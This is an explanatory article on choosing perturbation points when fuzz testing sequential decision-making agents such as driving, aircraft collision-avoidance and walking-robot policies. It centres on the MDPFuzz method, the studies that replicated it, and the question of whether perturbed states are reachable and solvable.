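# Choice of perturbation points when fuzz testing sequential decision-making agents

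## Where a test can intervene in a run of decisions

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, looks for faults in a program by running it many times on altered or random inputs and watching for failures. Software engineers developed it for programs that read and process an input, such as a music player that opens a file. Researchers now also apply it to agents that make a sequence of decisions, where each decision changes the situation for the next. These include driving systems, robot controllers, collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, and language models that work through a task step by step.

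The tester of a sequential decision-making agent has to choose a perturbation point, which is the step of the run and the part of the system to change. The tester can change only the starting conditions and let the run unfold, or intervene later, for example by moving a simulated car closer to an obstacle while it is driving. Later changes can put the agent in situations it rarely or never reaches by itself. Some of those situations could not arise in use, and an engineer may learn little about the agent's safety from a failure in one of them.

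### Fuzz testing

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, a 2018 survey by Manès, Han and colleagues, traces the word "fuzz" to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a program that fed streams of random characters to another program. Most fuzzers since then start with a pool of seeds, which are usually well-formed inputs, such as ordinary MP3 files for a music player. They repeatedly pick a seed, change it slightly (a mutation) and run the program on the result. A rule called an oracle determines whether each run counts as a failure. Early oracles checked only whether the program had crashed. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, lists more elaborate ones, including differential testing, which compares the outputs of two programs on the same input.

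Many fuzzers also use feedback. They record which code each run executes, and they add any input that executes new code to the pool of seeds for further mutation. One measure of coverage is the share of the code that the tests have executed so far. Manès and colleagues cite a report in which a 1% increase in code coverage raised the percentage of bugs found by 0.92%, which is the usual justification for trying to increase coverage.

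The loop carries over to agents with little change. *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (2021) applies it to simulated traffic, where the input is a driving scene and the crash signal can be a vehicle collision. Manès and colleagues define fuzzing by its use of inputs from outside the range that the program expects, an assumption that carries over less well. It is reasonable for a file reader, since anyone may send it a malformed file, but a car can't encounter a physically impossible situation. The tester of an agent therefore has to check whether the agent could encounter each altered situation.

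### States, policies and trajectories

Testers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. A state includes everything about the environment at one step that determines, together with the action, what can happen next. Earlier states therefore don't improve the prediction once the current state is known, which is called the Markov property. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and R gives a numerical score for what happened. The policy π is the rule the agent uses to pick its action, and today it is usually a trained neural network. One run produces a trajectory, or episode, which is the sequence of states and actions from first step to last.

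The agent's input is an observation, which may show the state incompletely or wrongly. The testing literature often treats the two as the same. For instance, *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) calls S the observation space. The difference matters when choosing a perturbation point, because a tester can falsify the observation without changing the state.

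The rest of this section uses the example of a car that approaches a stationary obstacle from 100 m away at up to 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s². The state consists of the car's distance from the obstacle and its speed, but the policy uses only the distance. It holds the speed constant until the car is 40 m away, brakes at 8 m/s² until 32 m, and then brakes at 5 m/s² until the car stops.

Stopping from speed v at a constant braking rate b takes v²/2b metres. The hard braking over the first 8 m reduces v² from 400 to 400 − 2 × 8 × 8 = 272, a speed of about 16.5 m/s. The gentler braking then needs 272/(2 × 5) = 27.2 m of the remaining 32 m, so the car stops 4.8 m short of the obstacle. A car that approaches more slowly stops even farther away, so a tester who varies only the speed at 100 m, within the limit of 20 m/s, will never see this policy crash.

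### Five places to intervene

But the policy has a weakness, which shows when the car is 30 m from the obstacle and still travelling at 20 m/s. A tester can intervene at five points to create that state.

The initial configuration is everything the tester fixes before the first step, including features the agent will meet only later. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) gives obstacle layout, friction and visibility range as examples. The tester could start the car at 30 m, or start it at 100 m as usual and cover the road from 40 m to 30 m with ice, so that the brakes do nothing on that stretch. The ice is part of the initial configuration even though it takes effect three seconds into the run.

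A tester with access to the simulator can also pause it at a later step and overwrite the state, moving the car from 40 m to 30 m. Software testers have long used a similar method called in-memory fuzzing. They save a snapshot of a program's memory after a slow start-up, then write each test case into that memory and run the program from there. Some fuzzers go further and call one function inside the program repeatedly without restoring the memory between calls. Manès and colleagues call the results of that shortcut unsound because a crash may not be reproducible. The tester cannot always construct the circumstances in which the real program would call the function, and earlier calls may leave side effects.

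The third place to intervene is the observation. If the tester blanks out the obstacle for half a second when the car is 40 m away, the car continues at 20 m/s and gets to 30 m without braking. The fourth is the action. The policy outputs a brake command, and the tester suppresses it for the same half second.

The fifth, a disturbance, is a change that the environment could make during a run, such as sensor noise, wind or another driver's move. For example, spray from a passing lorry could blind the sensor for half a second. This alters the observation exactly as the tester's blanking did, but the tester can now make only changes that spray could cause. The term is common in safety validation, the process of ensuring that a system operates correctly and safely in its environment (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020).

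*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks, mostly in robotics and control, can combine several of these changes in a single step. A first module turns the true state s into a false one, s̃, from which the policy chooses its action. A second module may alter that action before it reaches the environment, and a third may alter the environment's dynamics, for instance through friction or wind. The next state depends on the true s and the altered action. A false observation can therefore affect the run only through the agent's actions; if a memoryless agent would have chosen the same action from s, the false observation has no effect. The benchmark can apply each alteration at every step, once per episode or at intervals.

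Adding places and steps where a test can intervene makes the search much larger. With ten possible disturbances at each of 100 steps, a tester who disturbs one step has 1,000 options, and a tester who picks a disturbance for every step has 10¹⁰⁰. The number of disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run, which the Stanford AI Lab calls a main drawback of searching over them directly.

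### Reachable and solvable states

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sorts states by how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are those the agent encounters with more than some tiny probability when it follows its own policy from a permitted start. Off-policy states are those it would encounter only under some other policy. Unreachable states are valid states of the environment that no policy leads to. These definitions consider only actions. For an agent exposed to disturbances such as spray and ice, the states those disturbances can produce must also count as reachable, and they are off-policy if the agent does not enter them without a disturbance.

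Whether the agent could still succeed from a state is a separate question. Mehta and colleagues call a task solvable if at least one sequence of actions achieves its goal. By extension, a state is solvable for safety if some sequence of actions from it avoids failure. The car is in a solvable state if its stopping distance under full braking, v²/16, is less than the distance left.

| State of the car | How it can arise | Under the tested policy | Under full braking | Class |
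|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 m, 16.5 m/s | Normal run | Stops 4.8 m short | Stops 15 m short | On-policy, solvable |
| 30 m, 20 m/s | Half a second without braking after 40 m | Hits at 10 m/s | Stops 5 m short | Off-policy, solvable |
| 20 m, 20 m/s | One second without braking after 40 m | Hits at 14 m/s | Hits at 9 m/s | Off-policy, unsolvable |
| 40 m, 25 m/s | Cannot arise; the car's limit is 20 m/s | Hits at 13 m/s | Stops 0.9 m short | Unreachable, solvable |

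At 30 m the policy applies only 5 m/s² and would need 40 m to stop, while full braking needs 25 m, so the crash is avoidable and the policy is at fault. At 20 m the car will crash whatever it does, so a crash from there is not evidence that the policy brakes badly. In the last row, the policy performs badly in a state that a better policy would survive, but a car with this speed limit will never reach that state.

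The same arithmetic gives the longest missed detection after which the car can still avoid a crash under this policy. At 20 m/s, the car stops in time if it first brakes more than 37 m from the obstacle, which allows a gap in detection of just under 0.15 seconds. A longer gap, up to 0.75 seconds, causes a crash that full braking on redetection would have prevented. After an even longer gap, the car is within 25 m of the obstacle and can't stop in time even with full braking. A tester who tries only gaps of a second or more will record a crash every time and miss the flaw in the braking rule.

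The tester rarely has a formula for solvability. Mehta and colleagues run a search program, independent of the agent, that tries sequences of actions in the simulator. If it finds a safe plan where the agent failed, the agent is at fault. Finding no safe plan is weaker evidence, because the search stops at a maximum depth and could miss one.

Witty and colleagues instead distinguished between off-policy and unreachable states. They tested agents on a version of Amidar, a game much like Pac-Man in which the player scores by travelling along the line segments of a board while avoiding five enemies. To create off-policy states, they let the agent play for between 100 and 900 steps and then forced it to take 10 or 20 random actions, or they had it take over partway through a game played by a person or another agent. To create unreachable states, they edited the board by removing or shifting enemies,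 adding a segment, marking up to four segments as already filled, or putting the player on a random tile. In one case, filling a single segment cut the agent's score by an order of magnitude, although it left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level.

The agent did worst with filled segments and random player positions, where it often stood still. But agents trained on those altered boards reached 77% and 90% of the normal score, so the boards were playable and the original agent's failure on them was largely avoidable.

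Those boards never occur in the unaltered game, so it is unclear whether failing on them matters. Witty and colleagues argue that such tests show whether an agent has learned the game or only the situations in which it practised. *Explore-Go* (2024), a paper on training, argues that an agent that learns to act well in more of the reachable states is also more likely to cope with unreachable ones. A failure in an unreachable state is therefore a reason to suspect the policy in other states, but it is not enough to predict that the policy will fail in use.

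### When a later edit equals a new start

Witty and colleagues made all their edits to the board before play began, so changing only the initial state does not guarantee realism. The step at which a tester intervenes may matter less than it seems. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2022), in *MDPFuzz*, explicitly describe a choice between mutating initial states and mutating intermediate ones. For one large class of agents, the Markov property makes these two options nearly equivalent.

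Take two runs of the car. In the first, the tester starts it at 30 m and 20 m/s. In the second, the car drives normally from 100 m, and as it passes 40 m the tester moves it to 30 m with its speed unchanged. Write p(s′ | s) for the probability that s′ follows s under the policy, which is the sum over all actions a of π(a | s) × T(s′ | s, a). The probability that the states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ follow the edited state s is then

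p(s₁ | s) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | sₙ₋₁).

This product does not include the time of the edit or any state before it. From the edit onwards, the second run repeats the first. The two runs match step for step if nothing in the simulation is random, and otherwise they have the same probabilities. This holds even if the tester chooses the moment by watching the run, as with the rule "when the car first comes within 40 m", provided the rule uses only what has happened so far. *The strong Markov property*, a chapter on the theory of Markov chains, gives the theorem that covers such moments.

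The result holds only if the state is complete. If worn brakes or a second car behind the obstacle affect what happens next, they belong in the state and must be the same in both runs. The state may also need to include the step number. Gu and colleagues let the dynamics and the policy vary with the step number and end every run after a fixed number of steps. If that number is 100, an edit at step 60 leaves 40 steps in which a failure can occur, while a fresh start leaves 100. The oracle must also use only what follows the edit, because one that adds up the reward of the whole run can give different verdicts on two identical endings.

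With those conditions met, the two choices differ only in which states the tester permits and how probable those states are. A tester who only permits runs to start at 100 m, and adds no ice or spray, cannot find the car's weakness. One who also permits a start at 30 m and 20 m/s finds it immediately, without interrupting a run. One who overwrites the state in mid-run and accepts any state the simulator can represent can find it too, along with crashes at 25 m/s that no driver will ever have. Probability matters because a tester with enough freedom can almost always force a failure, as the thesis *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* observes. A crash after a common sensor fault therefore deserves more attention than one after a freak event.

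The equivalence does not hold for agents with memory. Mazouni and colleagues distinguish stateless agents, whose network responds only to the current input, from stateful ones, whose recurrent network retains information from earlier inputs. Suppose the car's software estimates its closing speed from successive distance readings taken a tenth of a second apart. If the tester starts the car at 30 m, the software has no earlier reading for comparison. If spray hid the obstacle for half a second, the software misses five readings and then receives one of 30 m. If the tester moved the car from 40 m to 30 m between two readings, the software calculates a closing speed of 100 m/s. It might then brake fully, which would hide the flaw, or discard the reading as an error and not brake at all, which would lead to a crash caused by the test itself.

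The jump from 40 m to 30 m lacks coherence, which requires that each state could have followed from the one before. Both states are reachable, but the second cannot directly follow the first. A memoryless policy responds to a state in the same way no matter how that state was reached. But even a network without recurrence may have some memory in its input. The Amidar agents, for example, received the current screen together with the three before it. If Witty and colleagues had edited the board mid-game, the network's input would have contained both old and new boards for the next three frames.

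Testers who change a simulation while it runs often write rules by hand to keep it coherent. Mazouni and colleagues describe two systems for testing self-driving software, DeepCollision and MORLOT, which each train a second agent to alter traffic or weather during the drive. The systems' developers had to prevent the agent from changing the weather too quickly, among other things.

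## MDPFuzz: changing only the starting conditions

MDPFuzz, a fuzzer by Pang and colleagues, avoids the need for such rules by making every change before the first step. It alters a starting state, lets the agent and the simulator run undisturbed, and checks whether a crash follows. It uses only the sequence of states and the total reward from each run, so a tester can apply it to a commercial system without access to the network or its training data.

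### The objection to changing later frames

Most earlier work on testing neural networks dealt with models that process each input separately, such as image classifiers. A tester can add rain to one photograph without considering the next one. A driving agent, however, responds to a continuous series of camera frames. Pang and colleagues therefore change only the scene at step 0 and leave the simulator to generate every later frame. They accept that altering frames anywhere in the series would enlarge the testing surface and might expose more defects. In a preliminary trial, they found that altering a simulated car's surroundings partway through a drive could change its steering. But the altered scene did not fit the frames around it, so they argue that a defect found this way may not imply a real one.

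The objection covers two kinds of change because the paper defines a state as what the agent observes. Adding a rain filter to one camera frame changes only the observation, and the road in the simulator stays dry. Moving another vehicle in the simulator changes the actual state of the environment, so all later frames show the vehicle continuing from its new position.

### The steering experiment

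Pang and colleagues did intervene at later steps in one experiment, to support their choice of oracle. Many earlier testers counted a network as faulty if its output changed when they altered the input in a way that should not matter. Pang and colleagues consider this too strict, because an agent that acts ten times a second can correct a wrong action almost at once. They count only concrete failures, such as collisions.

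The driving agent came from *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) and was trained to drive using a single front camera. It had won the camera-only track of a competition in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In a first demonstration, Pang and colleagues forced the steering from 0.02 (almost straight ahead) to 0.5 (a right turn) two seconds into a drive. The car was back to normal within a few frames.

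They then ran the agent 1,000 times from random starts. Each run lasted ten seconds, or 100 frames, and in randomly chosen frames they forced the steering fully left or fully right. Forcing it in one frame per run, or 1% of frames, caused no collisions. Collisions occurred in 1.5% of runs when they forced the steering in 5% of frames, 2.3% at 10%, 6.0% at 25% and 11.5% at 50%.

The paper contrasts these percentages with a count, the 164 collisions that MDPFuzz found by changing only the start. Averaged over three 12-hour sessions, MDPFuzz produced about 162 crashes from about 3,477 altered starts for this agent, or 4.7%. That is lower than the crash rate with half the frames forced, even though MDPFuzz searched for bad starts and the steering experiment chose its frames at random. The figures therefore don't show that the start is a more productive place to intervene.

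These results do show that this agent usually recovers from a brief wrong action. Toromanoff and colleagues trained it for a top speed of 40 km/h, at which a car covers about 1.1 m per frame, and the edge of the lane is 2 m from its centre, so one frame of bad steering can hardly take the car out of its lane before the agent responds. Zero collisions in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. The car in the earlier braking example crashes if it misses half a second of braking just after the 40 m mark, but the same fault at 80 m has no effect because the car isn't braking there. A tester who searched for the worst frame might have found a crash that random choice missed.

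The experiment does not support the objection to editing states, because Pang and colleagues did not edit any. They overrode the car's actions, and the simulator calculated each new state from the previous one as usual. Every run was therefore coherent under the simulator's rules from beginning to end, however strange the driving looked, so intervening late does not by itself break coherence.

### Edited states and agents that use several frames

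The objection is also in tension with the paper's own model of the task. Pang and colleagues assume the Markov property. For an agent without memory, this makes editing the state mid-run equivalent to starting a new run from the edited state with the same number of steps left. The jump itself therefore cannot cause a crash that the new run would not have.

An edit after step 0 may still create an unreachable state, for instance by placing a vehicle inside a building. The same problem can arise at step 0, where MDPFuzz relies on the simulator to reject impossible scenes. A tester could check later edits too. The check might be harder, since the speeds and half-finished manoeuvres in a moving scene must be consistent with each other, but the Markov property gives no reason to forbid later edits altogether.

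Agents that use several frames provide a more direct reason to change only the starting conditions. Toromanoff and colleagues' agent, used in the steering experiment, joins four consecutive camera images into a single input so that its network can detect motion. If a tester moves a lorry 10 m closer in mid-run, the agent's next three inputs will mix old and new images, as the Amidar agents' inputs would have after a mid-game edit. If the agent then swerves and hits a wall, it may be reacting to an apparent speed that no real lorry could reach.

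Other driving agents don't have this difficulty. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) describes Learning by Cheating, an agent that receives one camera image and the car's current speed at each step. This input doesn't include the lorry's earlier positions, so the tester only has to make sure that the edited scene is possible and that the speed reading agrees with it.

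Even with a four-frame agent, a tester can make some edits safely. For example, changing a street that the car has not yet turned into leaves all the recent images intact. If nothing in that street has affected the run so far, the result is the same as if the tester had changed it before the start. The coherence objection therefore applies only to changes after step 0 that clash with something the agent remembers or something the simulation has already used.

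### How the search works

MDPFuzz adapts the usual fuzzing loop, with starting states as seeds. It spends two hours sampling permitted starts at random and then fuzzes for 12 hours. For each seed it estimates a sensitivity, which measures how much a small change to the start alters the total reward. The algorithm runs the agent from the seed and from a slightly altered copy, and calculates

sensitivity = |r − r′| / ‖Δs‖,

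where r and r′ are the two total rewards and ‖Δs‖ is the size of the alteration. If the rewards are 80 and 50 and the alteration has size 2, the sensitivity is 15. The fuzzer picks seeds with a probability proportional to this number. Among three seeds with sensitivities of 15, 4 and 1, it would pick the first 75% of the time. Pang and colleagues expect a seed where small changes matter a lot to lead to more varied behaviour.

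After picking a seed, MDPFuzz adds random noise to it, checks that the result is a valid start, and runs the agent for a fixed number of steps. If the agent crashes, MDPFuzz records the start as a failure and does not use it as a seed. Otherwise, MDPFuzz adds the altered start to the pool if the run earned less reward than the parent seed's run or if its sequence of states was unusual enough.

The reward condition works because driving agents typically lose reward for collisions, red lights and other infractions, so a falling total suggests that the agent is closer to failing. Pang and colleagues note that users can look for other kinds of failure if those also produce low rewards. The search would have little guidance toward a fault that barely changes the reward.

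The second condition is the fuzzer's measure of coverage, which the paper calls freshness. MDPFuzz estimates how common a sequence of states is among the sequences it has already recorded, and treats a low value as a sign of something new. The direct method, comparing a new sequence with every stored one, took 54 seconds for a pool of 1,000 sequences and 157 seconds for 3,000. MDPFuzz needs 0.25 seconds whatever the size of the pool, because the Markov property lets it split a sequence into pairs of neighbouring states:

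p(s₀, …, sₘ) = p(s₀) × [p(s₀, s₁) / p(s₀)] × … × [p(sₘ₋₁, sₘ) / p(sₘ₋₁)].

Each p is a probability density, which is high where the recorded data are dense and low where they are sparse. Each bracket estimates how likely a state is to follow the previous one. The fuzzer needs only two models, one for single states and one for pairs. Both are Gaussian mixture models, which approximate the distribution of the data by adding several bell-shaped curves. A method called DynEM adjusts the curves as new sequences arrive, so the fuzzer never has to refit them from scratch.

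For example, take a run of three states with p(s₀) = 0.2, p(s₁) = 0.1, p(s₀, s₁) = 0.06 and p(s₁, s₂) = 0.02. Its density is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012, so it is not fresh under a threshold of 0.01. If the pair s₁, s₂ were half as common, the density would fall to 0.006 and the run would count as fresh. An unusual transition between states can therefore make a run fresh even if each state is familiar by itself.

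In the paper's example of the update, a sequence has a density of 0.008, just under the threshold of 0.01. The fuzzer keeps the start and updates its models, which raises the sequence's density to 0.048. Similar sequences will now score above the threshold, so the fuzzer will discard their starts unless they reduce the reward.

For the CARLA agent, Pang and colleagues report a state size of 17 numbers for this calculation. A start in CARLA fixes the positions and angles of 100 vehicles, which 17 numbers cannot hold. What happens next may therefore depend on traffic that the recorded state leaves out, so the Markov property holds at best approximately for that state. The freshness score is a rough guide to novelty and may not distinguish two runs with different traffic.

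### What the starting conditions include

How much MDPFuzz can test depends on which starting conditions it can set in each simulator. Pang and colleagues applied it to five agents in four environments, where these conditions differ considerably.

In CARLA, the fuzzer changes the positions and angles of all 100 vehicles, including the agent's own. The agent always starts at a standstill. This suits an agent that uses several frames, because its car has no earlier motion that the images would need to show. However, a tester cannot start the car at speed and close to an obstacle, so MDPFuzz can find a failure in that situation only if the agent's own driving leads to it during the run.

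Pang and colleagues wanted every start to be solvable, so that any crash could be blamed on the agent. This was easy to ensure in CARLA, where the set-up guarantees that other vehicles won't cause a crash, so the agent can always avoid one by stopping. An agent that never moved would pass every test, because the oracle checks only for collisions with vehicles or buildings. The guarantee also excludes accidents that another driver starts, such as the one in October 2023 in which a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi.

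In one of the crashes, the car starts at rest, touching nothing, then accelerates without adjusting its steering and hits a fence after five seconds. The scene was solvable, because the car could have turned left or reversed, but it is less clear whether the car would ever set off from such a place in use. Toromanoff and colleagues started each training episode at a point on a lane and ended it if the car strayed more than 2 m from the lane's centre. MDPFuzz can shift the car a little with each mutation, and the shifts can add up because it also mutates starts that it has already altered. If the car ends up more than 2 m from the lane's centre, the agent has to drive from a position where its training would have stopped. A passing score in CARLA's validator shows that the scene is physically acceptable, but an operator would have to say whether the car may start there.

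The aircraft tests allow much more varied starts. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises an aircraft whether to turn and how sharply. Pang and colleagues tested a version made of 45 neural networks, changing the initial positions and speeds of both aircraft while keeping all speeds below 1,100 feet per second (about 335 m/s). A test can therefore start partway through an encounter, with both aircraft moving fast. Pausing a simulated flight and rearranging the aircraft could create the same situations, so being limited to initial conditions restricts the tester very little here.

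Ensuring that a start is solvable is harder with two moving aircraft, because neither can stop. Pang and colleagues say that every start they used allows some sequence of actions that avoids a collision, but they don't report checking this with a search for safe plans, as Mehta and colleagues do. The later repair of the networks by Pang and colleagues offers some indirect support. They labelled crash frames by hand with actions that would have avoided the collision, added randomly sampled sequences, and retrained the networks on the combined data. A new 12-hour session then found 29 crashes, down from 139. Average reward on 3,000 ordinary starts barely changed, from 30.73 to 30.74. The second session generated its own starts, so this doesn't establish that each of the original crashes was avoidable, but it suggests that many were.

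In the game Cooperative Navigation, several agents must reach a set of landmarks without colliding. MDPFuzz changes the initial positions of three agents, keeping them apart and setting their initial speeds to zero. As in CARLA, the agents could therefore avoid every collision by standing still.

BipedalWalker gives the clearest example of an initial change that takes effect later. A simulated two-legged robot tries to cross ground with steps, pits and stumps, and fails if its head touches the ground. MDPFuzz changes the order of the ground types before the robot sets off. The first 20 frames are always flat so that the robot can't fall immediately. Pang and colleagues also added a flat stretch between any two obstacles so that a robot taking the best actions could get across.

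Suppose MDPFuzz starts a run with a stump where the robot will arrive at step 150. The robot reaches it with the speed and leg position its own walking has produced, so the encounter is coherent even though the difficulty comes halfway through the run. If the tester instead added the stump at step 100, while it was still beyond the range of the robot's sensors, the robot would receive the same observations and fall or recover in the same way. In a test like this, when the change affects the agent matters more than when the tester makes it.

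The flat stretches make it easier to attribute a fall to the robot's decisions, but they also keep MDPFuzz from testing some terrain that a robot might encounter outdoors, such as a step directly before a pit. Knowing that the start was solvable also doesn't show which decision caused the fall. When the robot trips at timestep 150, it may already have been unable to recover for several timesteps, so an engineer still has to work out where in the run the mistake was.

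### Crashes in five agents

MDPFuzz found crashes in every agent. The counts below are averages over three 12-hour sessions, and the last column shows crashes per altered start.

| Agent and environment | Frames per run | Altered starts | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 starts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reinforcement learning, CARLA | 100 | 3,477 | 162 | 47 |
| Imitation learning, CARLA | 200 | 3,167 | 88 | 28 |
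| Reinforcement learning, BipedalWalker | 300 | 6,602 | 124 | 19 |
| Supervised networks, ACAS Xu | 100 | 161,543 | 136 | 0.8 |
| Jointly trained agents, Cooperative Navigation | 100 | 531,200 | 81 | 0.15 |

The aircraft and navigation simulators run much faster than the others, so the fuzzer could try many more starts. The rates can't be used to rank the agents by safety, because the environments permit different starts and the fuzzer is designed to move towards starts that reduce the reward or produce unfamiliar sequences. For the first CARLA agent, only one crash occurred in two hours of random sampling before the search began. A car in ordinary use would presumably crash in far fewer than 4.7% of its drives.

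Several crashes may also come from the same fault. The fuzzer doesn't mutate a start that has already led to a crash, but it can pick the parent seed again and produce several almost identical failures. If five cars fail to turn away from the same fence, they count as five crashes, even though one correction to the policy might prevent them all.

Pang and colleagues also ran MDPFuzz without the freshness condition, so an altered start could join the pool only if it reduced the reward. This version found fewer crashes in all five agents. For ACAS Xu, the two versions performed similarly for four hours. Then the one without freshness ran out of useful seeds, while the full version found another 37 crashes. However, when Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues repeated the work in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024), they did not find that the guidance led to more faults.

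Pang and colleagues also compared activity inside the networks during crash runs and normal runs. When they reduced the activity to two dimensions, crash runs formed groups clearly separated from both normal runs and runs from randomly altered starts. They used this difference to build a detector. It scored above 0.78 for every agent, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of abnormal from normal activity.

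The MDPFuzz paper interprets the pattern as evidence that the method reaches rarely used parts of the network's logic. It stresses that the crashes don't come from unrealistic states, since every starting state passed validation. But the network would probably also respond unusually to situations unlike anything in its training. The comparison includes states from throughout each run, so some of the difference may reflect an approaching collision. Unusual activity may help warn of a crash, but it can't show whether the starting state was realistic.

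### Failures that a change of start can miss

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that MDPFuzz may overlook bugs because it changes only the starting state. If nothing in the simulation is random, each start produces one trajectory, and the agent reaches every later state through its own actions. The fuzzer can reach a new situation only by finding a start that leads there. For example, it can test how the walking robot handles a stump, but not how the robot recovers after a gust of wind has tilted it, because the fuzzer cannot set wind in advance.

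Longer runs help somewhat because they give the agent's own errors more time to accumulate, and Pang and colleagues suggest them for agents that are hard to crash. They also consider altering roads and buildings in addition to adding noise to existing values, but expect the alterations to require handwritten templates for each environment. Neither change would test how the agent responds to a disturbance during the run.

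MDPFuzz still predicts that changing several states in the middle of a run would produce unrealistic sequences. For future work, it proposes finding an efficient way to generate realistic "mutated paths". In the braking example, half a second of spray over the sensor would create one, because the car would drive from 40 m to 30 m instead of jumping there.

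## Repeat studies of fuzzing from the start

Two later studies reran MDPFuzz and compared it with other ways of searching among initial states. They show how many failures, and how many kinds of failure, a tester can find by perturbing only the initial state. Neither compares this with perturbing later states, so they can't show what a tester misses by leaving the rest of the run alone.

### MDPFuzz without its coverage measure

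Mazouni, Spieker, Gotlieb and Acher first ran the code published by Pang and colleagues, both unchanged and with its bugs fixed. They then reimplemented the method from scratch and gave each fuzzer 5,000 tests per environment instead of a fixed number of hours. They added three environments to the original four: Cart Pole, in which a cart keeps a pole balanced; Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft lands on a pad; and Taxi, in which a taxi carries a passenger across a grid. In all seven, they compared MDPFuzz with random testing and with the reduced version that ignores freshness.

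The reduced version found at least as many faults as the full one in every environment, including 175% more in ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA. Both beat random testing everywhere except in Lunar Lander. Every method ran the same number of tests, so the time MDPFuzz spends calculating freshness doesn't explain its lower fault counts. Outside CARLA, that calculation took longer than running the agents.

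Pang and colleagues reported that removing freshness led to fewer crashes being found for every agent. Their published code includes a version without freshness only for BipedalWalker, and that version still calculates freshness but doesn't use it. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the other comparisons worked the same way. If so, the reduced version would have lost its speed advantage, but this doesn't explain why it found fewer crashes than the full one.

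The formula for freshness may be part of the problem, because it multiplies one ratio for each step, and these ratios can be greater than 1. A hundred ratios of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, while a hundred of 1.1 multiply to nearly 14,000. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most scores were close to either zero or infinity, and that raising the threshold from 0.01 to 1 made little difference. A tester can hardly use such scores to tell a slightly unusual run from a very unusual one. They also tried 20 combinations of the method's other two settings, and none was consistently better.

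The evidence is less consistent for CARLA. When Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the repaired original code there for 24 hours, the full version found more faults than the reduced one, but with their own code the reduced version found more. They ran each method only three times in CARLA, where other vehicles choose some turns at random and a tester can't fix those turns in advance.

Lunar Lander shows how much a set of starts can leave out. The spacecraft always begins at the top centre, and Mazouni and Gotlieb kept the ground the same in every run, so the tester could vary only the two numbers that define the initial push. They mapped the failures by running the agent from four million evenly spaced pushes. About 0.5% of the pushes led to failure, concentrated in parts of the map. Random testing should therefore find about 25 failures in 5,000 tests. The fuzzers did no better, although small changes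 to a promising start ought to work well when failures lie close together.

Even with four million starts, the map covers only undisturbed descents from one point over one landscape. A tester could not draw such a map for CARLA, where a start in this study consists of 406 numbers.

### A fuzzer that altered final states by mistake

The published code for Cooperative Navigation had a bug that changed which state the fuzzer altered. For each seed in the pool, the code stored a reference to the simulator's own record of the starting state, when it should have stored a copy. The simulator updated that record during the run, so by the end the seed held the final state.

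Suppose an agent starts 0.7 units from its landmark and travels there. The seed should still place the agent 0.7 units away, but now places the agent at the landmark. When the fuzzer next picks this seed, it moves the agent slightly, perhaps by 0.02 units, and starts a game that is almost over.

Such games end quickly, so the fuzzer can run many more of them in 12 hours. When Mazouni and Gotlieb repaired the code, the number of tests fell by more than half. Only the unrepaired code reproduced the original finding that freshness helped in this game. They concluded that the bug was present when Pang and colleagues ran their experiments. The 531,200 altered starts in the original results therefore probably include many games that restarted near their end.

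A second bug affected the sensitivity scores. The code altered each sampled start but did not use the altered version for the second run of the game. By itself, this would have made every sensitivity zero, because both runs would have been identical. The first bug hid this, because the stored state had changed by the time the second run began.

So a fuzzer designed to change only initial states was changing final ones. The altered states were close to states the agents had reached on their own, so they weren't necessarily unrealistic, but they left the agents very little to do. A tester wouldn't have noticed this from the crash count or the number of tests. Recording the simulator's state just before the agent's first action and comparing it with the state the fuzzer was supposed to set would be a more direct check. Replaying a stored seed and checking for the same trajectory would also have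 exposed the bug.

A smaller mistake in BipedalWalker meant that about 20% of mutations changed nothing. Comparing each altered start with its parent would have caught it. Fixing the mistake did not change the results.

### Looking for variety among starts

In CARLA and Cooperative Navigation, random testing found widely different kinds of faults, while the fuzzers' faults fell into a few groups. A search guided by falling rewards can keep finding the same kind of failure. Three later methods try to avoid this by also considering how the agent behaves after the start, though they still change only the initial state.

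*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) uses quality-diversity search, which sorts starts by the behaviour they lead to. For Lunar Lander, it describes each run by the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground, and divides the possible values into a 50 by 50 grid. Each cell keeps only the start that earned the least reward, and the search alters these starts to make new ones. A start that leads to a gentle landing on the far left therefore isn't replaced by one that leads to a hard landing in the centre.

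In 5,000 tests, this search found up to 206% more faults in Lunar Lander than random testing. Its faults filled 189% more cells, but the final states of the failed runs were up to 30% closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many different places and then hit the same edge of the landscape. If so, a tester would count more kinds of failure by comparing the landings than by comparing the collisions. In BipedalWalker, the search found 30% more faults than random testing but no clearly wider range of faulty behaviour.

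Someone has to choose the two numbers that describe a run. In *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues later used runs with random variation to define a general description that requires no knowledge of the task.

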